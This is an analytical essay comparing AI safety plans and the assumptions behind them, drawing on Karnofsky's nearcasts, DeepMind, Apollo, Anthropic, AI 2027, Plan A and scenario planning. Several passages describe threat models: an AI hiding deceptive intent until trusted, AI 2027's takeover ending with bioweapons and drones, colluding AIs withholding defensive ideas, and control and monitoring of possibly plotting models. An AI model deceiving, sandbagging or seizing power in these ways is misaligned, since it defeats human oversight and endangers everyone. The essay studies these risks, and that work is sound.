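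The assumption that models are opaque has held up better. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky imagined an AI that behaved perfectly while it waited for people to put it in charge of almost everything. He said researchers might find some signs inside it that it was thinking about deception, but would be unlikely to have convincing evidence if it had never behaved badly. In February 2026 he still described the size of the risk from AI that seeks power against people's wishes as highly uncertain. He thought there was a real chance that researchers would come to understand the risk very well, perhaps with AI's help, and also that they would have to make an educated guess.

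Automating research could change several conditions at once. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the company's higher capability thresholds for weapons and for AI research within two years. Anthropic has an interest in impressive AI, but its forecast covers about the same period as Magma's longest possible delay. If AI takes over much of the research during that period, Magma's lead, its methods and its ability to understand its own models could all change, so a planner couldn't treat them as fixed.

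### Governments and the missing agency

Karnofsky had hoped that company policies would lead to regulation. The 2023 playbook describes how this could happen: several leading companies adopt a voluntary standard, others follow to protect their reputations, and governments later make the standard compulsory. By February 2026, much of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed involved asking companies to have a safety policy. But he didn't think governments had come close to requiring ambitious protections, or a pause under certain circumstances.

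That leaves IAIA's role unfilled, at least as of early 2026. Karnofsky's agency finds dangerous projects and persuades governments to stop them, which a body that only receives companies' safety policies could not do. He also warned that the political environment might not last, so a redone nearcast should not assume that regulation will stay weak either. Political support for regulation can change within months of an accident or an election, much faster than an AI company can rebuild its security.

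### Redoing the nearcast

None of this refutes nearcasting, because Karnofsky meant analysts to repeat the exercise. If a 2022 nearcast describes 2026 badly, that is a reason to write a new one. The new one would probably describe models that learn largely from automatic tests, AI that does part of the research, and a leading company at most a few months ahead of several others.

The advice would change too, because a careful company with less time to delay would put more effort into measures that don't require delay. Karnofsky's recommendations have moved this way. In the 2025 interview he said that a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and tell the world what advanced AI can do. Even companies that don't care much about safety might adopt a measure that adds 1% to their costs, but they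 would not adopt one that requires a six-month wait.

He also argued that a few months could matter a great deal if a company used them to put AI of roughly human ability to work on safety, because the AI might do "millions of person-years" of work. Ten million copies working for three months at human speed would do 2.5 million person-years. But some work cannot be divided among copies. An experiment that takes two months to run will still take two months with ten million researchers. The company would also have to trust research by AIs whose safety it had not yet established.

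Analysts who know which conditions the advice in a nearcast depends on do not need to redo the nearcast every time the world changes. The Magma scenario's advice would be much the same if the economy grew by 2% or 6%, but most of it relies on a leading company being able to wait six months. A planner who doubts this needs to revisit the parts that use those months, even if every other condition still holds.

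Repeating a nearcast helps only with decisions that can wait. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, a nearcast from 2031 will describe the background much better than one from 2026. But some preparations take years, including building protection against state-backed hackers and setting up an international agency that governments trust. Anyone who starts them in 2026 has to rely on the 2026 nearcast, just as Shell had to approve a refinery five years before it opened. Planners therefore have to ask now how these preparations would turn out in a world unlike today's.

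## What other AI safety plans hold fixed

Karnofsky listed the conditions of his nearcast at the start, where readers could check them one by one. Anyone who writes an AI safety plan has to make assumptions about competing developers, governments, the economy, society's defences and the way AI works, but not everyone states them. A reader can ask which assumptions the writers stated, what evidence would make them drop an assumption, and whether they have considered worlds where it is false.

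### Assumptions about how AI works

Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit list. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). For illustration, they imagine a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They rely on five assumptions:

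- Developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which AI gains its abilities through learning and search, with ever more computing power and data.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

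The last assumption limits how much AI improves for a given increase in inputs, not how much it improves in a month. Suppose AI moves up one level with each tenfold increase in inputs. If a tenfold increase takes two years, researchers have two years to test their safety methods at each level. If automated research cuts this to a month, AI still passes through every level, but researchers have only a month at each. Shah and colleagues expect that they might then have to give AI more of the safety work.

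They also say the assumption about the current paradigm would be wrong if progress stalled or a new approach replaced the present one. If progress stalled, their plan would fail "relatively gracefully", because weaker AI needs fewer protections. If a new approach replaced the present one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink them fundamentally. They think neither will happen soon, partly because computing power and data can plausibly keep growing until 2030 and because no rival approach shows similar promise.

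The same paper defers some dangers because the abilities behind them still seemed distant in 2025. One is goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while working that its goals change. Shah and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen soon because AI was too poor at learning new skills on the spot. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and advised developers to keep monitoring how well AI learns new skills. Leading models have since come close to a perfect score on the original ARC-AGI. This does not show that goal drift is near, since a model may solve puzzles without being able to rethink its view of the world, but anyone who still wants to defer the problem needs a newer reason.

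Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes similar assumptions for a shorter period in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He asks what a company should do if it expects to build AI that can replace its top researchers by 2027. He assumes that this AI will be a transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. He also assumes that safety researchers will have better versions of their current tools but no major breakthroughs.

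He calls these assumptions conservative. Assuming no breakthroughs is conservative, because a breakthrough would make the company safer than he had planned for. But assuming that the design of the AI won't change is optimistic, because a new design could make his tools useless.

Hobbhahn does plan for two possibilities on one important question, which is whether a model's written reasoning will stay readable and accurate. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, but later ones may reason in a way that people can't follow. He would rely mainly on monitoring the written reasoning if it stays readable and accurate, and mainly on "control" if it doesn't. Control means restricting and checking an AI on the assumption that it may be plotting against its developers. He also says his view would change if heavy reinforcement learning led a model to develop its own language.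 He would then want its developer to tell others at once, and researchers to put significant effort into decoding the language.

A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also has a condition for giving up. Researchers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they found signs of bad intentions, they would look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again, until the model seemed safe. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why the problem looked intractable.

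This rule is sensible if the company has time to follow it. If each attempt takes six weeks and the company will accept a delay of only three months, it gets two attempts. Two failures are hardly enough to show a consistent pattern, so the company may run out of time before it knows it should change plans.

### What competitors will do

Hobbhahn states his assumptions openly. The company in his post will accept a delay of at most three months, whereas Karnofsky gave his fictional company at least six. Hobbhahn also assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and that there will be no major treaties and no bigger legislation in the United States or Britain.

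Some of his other assumptions are much more optimistic. He assumes there will be one project or a few, almost certainly in the United States, and that the American government and military will help protect them from theft and attack. He also assumes that the projects' leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first very capable AI for safety research, and that no war interrupts them. He lists several of these as conditions he hopes for but does not discuss. A reader who remembers only the word "conservative" could miss how much has to go well.

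Hobbhahn wants companies to accept costs up to twice as high in ordinary uses, and up to five times as high where the stakes are greatest, if this keeps a model's reasoning readable. He points out an inconsistency himself, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay these higher costs.

Assuming that governments will not act helps a company prepare for the worst, but it also removes from the plan any work that might persuade them to act. If everyone who writes a plan assumes this, governments may become less likely to act.

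Shah and colleagues mostly leave competitors out. They acknowledge that one developer's restraint may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead, and that criminals can switch to whichever AI has the weakest protections. If DeepMind's model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon and an equally capable rival refuses half, a determined criminal will use the rival. The paper describes technical safety as only half of the problem and leaves governance to others. That division is fair, but it means the paper offers no guidance to a company whose competitors ignore the paper's advice.

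Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a great deal once the company took competitors into account. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe, but otherwise the commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. The policy therefore assumed that a pause by Anthropic would make the world safer, or at least not more dangerous.

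An invented example shows when this is wrong. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build transformative AI first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company gets there first and 30% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company pauses, it cuts its own risk to 5%, but its chance of being first falls to 20%. The overall risk is now 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%, so the pause has raised the overall risk even though it made the company's own AI safer.

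Anthropic made this kind of argument when it moved away from pausing alone in version 3.0. The example supports the argument only because the rival is so much more dangerous. If the risk from the rival is 12% instead of 30%, a pause lowers the overall risk from 11% to 10.6%. The new policy therefore depends on a judgement about how dangerous Anthropic's competitors are.

It also depends on competitors continuing to race. A law binding every developer, or a credible promise by the closest rivals to stop too, would be a reason to drop this assumption. But each company's policy is part of the others' evidence about whether the race will continue. If every developer will pause only when the rest do, each can correctly say that nobody else is pausing.

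### Attack and defence in AI 2027

Writers can also hold part of the world fixed without noticing. *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, including the blogger Scott Alexander. They offered it as their best guess about the next few years, so it is a forecast rather than a plan, but a safety plan that starts from it will share its assumptions.

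In one of AI 2027's two endings, the leading American company, OpenBrain, trusts an AI that only pretends to be on its side. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He points out that this does not fit the rest of the scenario, in which medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

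He estimates what such defences could do about an airborne disease:

- Cleaner air cuts transmission to a quarter.
- Quick tests that tell people to stay at home cut it to a third of what remains.
- A modest boost to the immune system divides it by a further 1.5.

Together these divide transmission by 4 × 3 × 1.5, or 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves about 0.8 new infections per case, and a disease dies out when that number stays below one.

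Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, though, and at the lower end measles would still spread, with each case causing about 1.5 more. Multiplying the three figures also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. The comparison with measles leaves out that an AI can take the defences into account when it designs a weapon. Buterin thinks an already powerful AI might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing, but he does not claim that people would win easily.

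He states three conditions for his argument: the AI must not control everyone's police and defence systems, must not be able to hack them all at once, and must not be able to persuade people that they need no defence. He expects defenders to eventually have the advantage over hackers, because software developers could use AI to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. He admits he is more optimistic about this than most experts. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own loyal AI to warn them when something is trying to manipulate them.

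In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) answers that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength could block any particular attack. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, and fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of those companies would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

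This reply shifts the disagreement to whether the only AIs able to build good defences are on the wrong side. Kokotajlo needs to assume that they are, but he doesn't need to assume that defensive technology stands still in general. Abram Demski, a researcher who joined the discussion, also argues that if all the best AIs have formed an alliance, they can avoid inventing whatever would stop them, or build a poor version of it.

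The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that they could do this unnoticed. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed a very good idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo thinks the staff would never agree on what such a gap meant. He compares them to the public today, who cannot tell whether an AI company is behaving reasonably or trying to gather power. Davidson also argues that a six-month lag matters less if the factories and other infrastructure needed for a takeover take years to build.

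Kokotajlo concedes part of the objection. He says real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his colleagues kept short and simple, and that defenders would have more time if AI developed more slowly. He also invited Buterin to write his own version of the story, showing who builds the protective tools, when, and why the hostile AIs fail to stop them. Shell's planners made a similar demand of managers who expected plenty of oil.

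*AI 2027* offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its writers' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Such an offer is better at catching assumptions the writers stated than ones they did not know they had made, but a whole alternative scenario can reveal both.

### Governments and the economy in Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

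Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's main assumption about governments is that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its own interests and tries to cheat when cheating would benefit it. This is reasonable in a recommendation, because a plan addressed to the American government has to show what would happen if the government followed it.

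A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that this assumption requires America's leaders, by 2028, to share AI safety researchers' view of AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from the rivalry with China. The reader thought most politicians would treat AI and China as separate subjects, and also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, since it has legal powers that might allow this and many voters dislike the companies. If the reader is right, the plan also holds fixed the private ownership of AI companies.

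Plan A does not require the two governments to trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. For example, if all of a country's chips could do the necessary work in two months, 1.5% of them would take about 11 years.

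However, if somebody found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, the 11 years would shrink to little more than one. The plan therefore also depends on AI methods not becoming much more efficient. It includes measures to slow this kind of progress, but readers disagreed about whether these would be enough. In one online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a reader argued that researchers who are allowed to publish freely will probably find a far more efficient method. Another replied that about 90% of such progress depends on having a lot of computing power, and called the question an important crux.

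Plan A describes an economy very different from today's. AI soon becomes able to do most office work, and the economy grows by tens and even hundreds of per cent a year. Every American receives a dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Plan A also considers how this growth would affect the treaty. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%, the first will be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. The weaker country might then fear for its safety, so both countries agree to keep the fastest growth in special zones that each can monitor.

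The plan also doesn't assume that the treaty will last. Alexander mentions that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years and that the main arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after several decades. The risk of collapse is his strongest reason for not going too slowly. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30.

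*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer halt, potentially lasting decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. It treats adoption in the near future as unlikely and describes stages that would lead up to the agreement. The two proposals suit different circumstances. If the safety problem takes 25 years to solve, ten years of calm will not be enough, however well the treaty works. If treaties rarely survive a change of government, a 25-year plan will probably fail before it finishes.

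It is less clear what would persuade Plan A's writers to abandon it. Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, reports that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. But someone can think a plan unlikely and still consider it the best one to aim for. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". It would still matter, because under the plan governments would have spent years hunting for chips and restricting a useful technology.

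### Plans for more than one world

Plan A does sketch alternatives, such as Plan S, in which governments try to gain more than 25 years. One of its writers said in the AI Futures Project discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A, but that he had described the alternatives in less detail and left their endings open. Readers can therefore check Plan A step by step but not the alternatives, which may make Plan A look stronger than it is.

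Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives several scenarios more equal weight. He starts with the amount of political will to make AI safe, which determines how long people can spend on safety work before they must go ahead. His Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's, though both allow about ten years.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
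| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | Little or none |

Karnofsky's Magma scenario falls between Plans B and C. Such a list lets a planner start work without first deciding which world is coming. A small team can prepare for Plan D, and if its company or government later becomes more willing to wait, the team already knows what it would do with the extra time.

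Like Shell's first-generation scenarios, Greenblatt's plans vary only an obvious uncertainty, in this case political will, although each plan sets out what somebody should do. But planners should not treat political will as outside their control, since their own work can change it. If the risk of catastrophe is 40% under Plan D and 10% under Plan A, a campaign that made Plan A five percentage points more likely and Plan D five points less likely would cut the overall risk by 1.5 points. A team that takes Plan D as given would not count that benefit.

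Scenario sets vary more of the background assumptions. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures. In one, businesses find that AI isn't much use to them without extensive customisation, security reviews and staff training. Investors lose interest, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. The scenario lists assumptions like these, so readers can see what would have to happen for AI to disappoint.

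CFG names Shell's 2025 energy scenarios among the models for its own scenarios. It contrasts such sets with a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which followed a single path. CFG's five futures are not a safety plan, but a government could use them to test one. Before paying to track every AI chip, it could work out what the programme would cost if investors lost interest in AI in 2028, and what the consequences of having no programme would be if they didn't. Shell's planners made the same comparison with their phantom scenarios.

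## Do AI safety plans have an official future?

Lizka Vaintrob, who writes about AI strategy, thinks discussions of AI risk often seem to assume that the world will still be "normal" when the AI people most need to prepare for arrives, because earlier AI won't have changed much. She calls this assumption "present reality + AGI", and thinks that if it is wrong, most of their preparation could be nearly worthless. She argues this at greater length with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). They write that many people who plan for AI appear "anchored to some implicit or received wisdom" in which only the fastest and most decisive changes count.

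They do not use the term "official future", but their complaint resembles Wack's about Shell. In the terms of scenario planning, the argument is:

1. An official future is a single, untested picture of the future on which decisions rest.
2. AI safety plans rest on a single picture, in which AI changes and the rest of the world hardly does.
3. Nobody has tested this picture.
4. The changes it leaves out would alter what the plans recommend.
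5. So AI safety plans have an official future, and relying on it could lead planners to do the wrong things.

An official future can be correct, so this argument cannot show that the world will change before transformative AI arrives. At most, it shows that planners have not checked whether this will happen, although a lot depends on the answer.

### One picture or several?

Vaintrob reports an impression of how people talk, without counting plans. *Foundational Beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar impression that many AI safety strategies do not fully engage with the complexity of the real world.

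Some evidence suggests that planners borrow their picture of the future from one another. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a plan for Magma, the fictional AI developer that Karnofsky took from Cotra. A writer who borrows the company probably also borrows some of the assumptions about its situation. The three Forethought researchers suspect that people focus too much on sudden transitions because these are easier to visualise than a world that AI has already transformed. Karnofsky gave ease as one of his reasons for choosing the Magma scenario. Ease is a good reason to analyse a scenario first, but people tend to mistake it for likelihood.

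But the second premise isn't true of all AI safety plans. Greenblatt wrote separate plans for four levels of political will, and in the AI Futures Project's Plan A the economy changes beyond recognition before superintelligence arrives. In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argued that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods gives reliable predictions, and proposed using scenario planning in work on existential risk. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios to help policymakers test their assumptions.

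But a set of scenarios is not a plan, and the British set includes a notice that it is not a statement of policy. A department could publish five scenarios and still spend its whole budget on one of them, much as the internet company with the "Gruel" scenario did.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, objecting to writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress. Both complaints can apply to the same writer, who may assume that almost nothing changes until AGI arrives and almost everything changes afterwards. Safety plans mostly cover the period before and during AGI's arrival, so the assumption of little change is the one that affects their advice.

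### Stated assumptions and tested ones

Karnofsky listed the conditions of his nearcast, said which one he doubted most, and explained why he kept it. Kahn's standard was whether planners had looked for objections, and by that standard Karnofsky at least partly tested his picture of the future. Shell's managers had done nothing comparable before the scenarios.

As evidence for the third premise, the Forethought researchers say planners pay far less explicit attention to which effects of AI will come first than to when AGI will arrive. They think the order matters at least as much. They were about to publish more work on the order, so they had a reason to call it neglected. But their description is plausible, since a plan's date for AGI is usually easy to find and its account of the years before then is often short.

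People can also stop treating an assumption as an assumption after it is published. Suppose a foundation accepts a nearcast as a working hypothesis and spends $20 million on a programme that fits it, training 40 people to advise a leading AI company during a short, sudden transition. Three years later the foundation wants an outside review, and finds that most of the people qualified to do it came through the programme. Everyone remembers that the nearcast was only a hypothesis, but the foundation now has staff, partners and a reputation suited to that kind of transition, and changing course would be much harder than at the start.

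A funder can reduce this danger by recording, for each grant, which condition of the nearcast it depends on and what would happen to the money if that condition failed. Someone then has to check the conditions often enough. The Government Office for Science developed its scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and updated them in June 2026. A funder who relied on these editions would have waited 14 months for the update, in a field that changes within months.

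Forecasting how society will change may not be a good way to test the picture either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a story about the years up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call his predictions about AI itself eerily accurate. But they say his predictions about its social effects were, overall, not even in the right direction, and that he conceded this.

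This is a reasonable defence of holding society fixed, because assuming no change can be more accurate than a bad forecast. If unemployment is going to rise from 4% to 6%, a forecast of no change will be off by two percentage points, while a forecast of a fall to 3% will be off by three. But for a planner who has to prepare for change in either direction, a range of 3% to 8% is more useful than a single figure of 4%.

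### Short timelines and early effects

The sooner transformative AI comes, the less the world will have changed by then. A planner who expects it in 2028 can reasonably assume the same constitutions and large companies as today, and many of the same politicians, but one who expects it in 2040 cannot. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity* considers arrival within a decade among the most treacherous cases because society would have little time to prepare and adapt.

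However, how much the world changes also depends on what AI can do along the way. AI that falls slightly short of transformative could still put many people out of work or change how wars are fought. The Forethought researchers give three reasons to expect large effects of this kind before AGI:

- Today's AI already seems close to the kinds of system that could bring about important changes.
- Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so there should be a period with very capable AI that is not yet AGI.
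- People can take up a technology quickly once it is good enough.

The first two reasons suggest that such AI will exist, but not that people will have time to use it. If it appears in 2028 and AGI follows in 2029, most companies will still be rewriting their procedures when AGI arrives. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third reason, and the evidence on how quickly people adopt AI is mixed.

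If AI speeds up AI research, it could also advance a great deal while the world outside the laboratories at first looks the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this is the company's own figure and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, says it is entirely possible that automated research will greatly accelerate AI while most of the public and most policymakers do not really notice. That would bring about something like Karnofsky's scenario, even if he chose it for convenience.

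### The case for expecting slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the most developed argument that institutions will change slowly. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, deciding to adopt those products, and the wider changes in companies, habits and laws that follow. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, and that faster progress in AI methods does not remove the limits on the other stages.

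Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. They gained much more after redesigning whole factories around production lines, which also required different training and ways of organising work.

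Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

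In 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. When asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

Scott Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people are already adopting AI quickly. He cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used it to help write code. Both sides' figures can be right because they measure different things. If 79% of legal professionals use AI for 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, it accounts for about 2.5% of the profession's working time. Alexander's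 figures are better evidence that people will try a tool quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor's are better evidence that people take longer to reorganise their work around it. All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, so neither side should rely on them for long.

This matters for the charge because anyone who accepts these reasons can expect continuity based on them, rather than simply by starting from the present and adjusting too little.

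Planners need to be careful about borrowing this conclusion, though. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change partly because they reject the idea that AI will suddenly become vastly more capable than people who use AI. A nearcast combines their view that institutions change slowly with the sudden transition they reject, and they warn that people who mix the two views may contradict themselves.

The combination can still be consistent. Courts, hospitals and air traffic control may change slowly while a few AI companies move fast. Similarly, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, expects regulation, court cases and old computer systems to slow the automation of the economy even if AI models improve quickly. Whether slow institutions make people safer depends on where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI,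 so slow deployment leaves time to respond. But it may not leave that time if an AI escapes from a company's computers during training. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Politics can change in unexpected ways even when institutions change slowly. The same two writers say that AI companions and the harm some chatbots do to people's mental health surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised by 2025. Voters can turn against AI companies within a year even if hospitals take twenty years to change how they work. So the argument for slow change is a much better reason to assume that the structure of the economy will stay fixed than to assume that public opinion will.

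### Which recommendations would change?

Vaintrob and her colleagues defend the fourth premise by describing three ways AI could develop and asking what planners should do in each:

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | Suggested priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion: AI has modest effects until a breakthrough makes it improve very rapidly | Much like today's | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown |
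| Turbocharged economy: AI first drives growth in many industries | AI is a much bigger political issue, and different groups may hold power | Work out legal and technical rules for AI agents, and keep power balanced among people |
| Epistemics first: AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together | People with the right AI understand their situation far better, and may be able to cooperate on a large scale | Prepare ambitious agreements, and guard against AI that misleads its users |

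Only the first path looks like Karnofsky's scenario. Someone who expects the third should spend less on plans that depend on how governments make decisions now, because those methods may be outdated by the time anyone needs the plan.

Contrary to Vaintrob's fear, these differences do not make most preparation worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. Better security against theft would also help in any case. But Narayanan and Kapoor also identify policies that help in one scenario and do harm in another. "Nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, it would mainly make a few companies more powerful and leave society less resilient. Encouraging open-source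 AI would help if AI is a normal technology but could do harm if superintelligence arrives. The fourth premise therefore holds for recommendations like nonproliferation and largely fails for policies that help however AI develops.

Karnofsky argued that a planner may accept all this and still concentrate on a sudden transition, because few other people would be ready for it. The Forethought researchers take this argument seriously, but answer that in practice people who care about AI safety are often not well placed to help in a sudden transition. They also point out that people in the 2030s can work on the problems of the 2030s, probably with far more AI to help them, but only people today can influence AI's first large effects. Some protections take years to build, though, so today's planners can't leave every later problem to their successors.

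Planners who treat the background as fixed can also miss chances to change it. If good coordination tools would make superintelligence easier to handle, planners could try to speed up their development so that they arrive before superintelligence does. In the comments on Vaintrob's post, a reader warned that a government with authoritarian tendencies might get such tools first and use them to make its power permanent. Vaintrob replied that she was worried about this kind of outcome too.

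### What has to go right

Shell's planners tested managers' expectations by listing everything that would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. The same method works on a nearcast. Take a plan in which a leading AI company pauses before releasing transformative AI and uses the time to make it safe. The chances below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | Illustrative chance |
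|---|---|
| The company recognises that transformative AI is near | 60% |
| It can wait at least six months | 25% |
| Its safety methods suit the AI it has built | 70% |
| Its leaders use the time for safety | 60% |
| Nobody steals the model during the wait | 70% |

Four of the five conditions are more likely than not, but the chance that all of them hold is only about 4.4%.

A low figure undermined the three-miracles scenario because Shell's managers were relying on the miracles to happen. It does not refute a safety plan in the same way, because a safety planner is trying to bring the conditions about. The plan may also partly work, since a company that can wait only three months may still get some of the benefit. The list of conditions is more useful for deciding what to work on. Raising the chance of a six-month wait from 25% to 50% would double the overall figure to 8.8%, while raising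 the chance of preventing theft from 70% to 90% would bring it only to 5.7%.

The planner can also look for a plan that needs fewer things to go right. If the other chances stay the same, a plan that works without the wait has a 17.6% chance of success, compared with 4.4% for the original. Suppose the original plan cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points when it works, and the more modest plan cuts it by 8. On average, the original then cuts the risk by about 0.9 points (0.044 × 20) and the modest plan by about 1.4 (0.176 × 8).

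Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the numbers. They argue that nobody can properly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a good reason not to base a policy on 4.4%, but a planner can learn from the list without trusting that figure. For example, anyone who gives a six-month wait at most a 25% chance cannot give the whole plan a higher chance.

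### What has already happened

In Wack's work, predetermined elements gave managers a reliable basis for reasoning. AI planners have a few as well, though some are less certain than they seem.

Data centres are the closest equivalent to oil fields. A very large one takes a year or more to build, so those under construction in late 2026 give a rough upper limit on the computing power available in 2027. The actual amount could be lower, because owners can cancel a project halfway. The limit on what AI can do is much looser, because researchers may find ways to get more out of the same chips.

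Dates set by law are less certain than buildings. The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk AI, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so a planner who had treated the original date as predetermined would have been wrong. Election dates are firmer. The United States will elect a president in November 2028, so a plan that relies on the current administration's attitude to AI can do so only until January 2029, whoever wins.

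Developers cannot take back a model once they have published it for anyone to download. If the model turns out to help criminals, people will still have copies, and a plan that depends on restricting access has to allow for that.

The most important predetermined element may be the effect of existing AI on society. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody knows what that effect will be over the next three to five years, even if AI's abilities stop improving. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, an essay on what to do if AGI arrives after 2030, finds that today's AI is already creating some of the pressures people expect from more advanced systems. In Wack's Ganges comparison, the rain has already fallen, but planners, unlike the people of Benares, do not know where the water will go. They can still conclude that the world will be different in five years, so they can reasonably assume "a world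 like today's" for 2027 but not for 2035.

### If transformative AI comes late

Shell also calculated how much it would regret preparing for a disruption that came 5 or 15 years late. These periods suit AI safety quite well, because in 5 years a student can finish a doctorate or a new institute can become established, and 15 years is a large part of a career.

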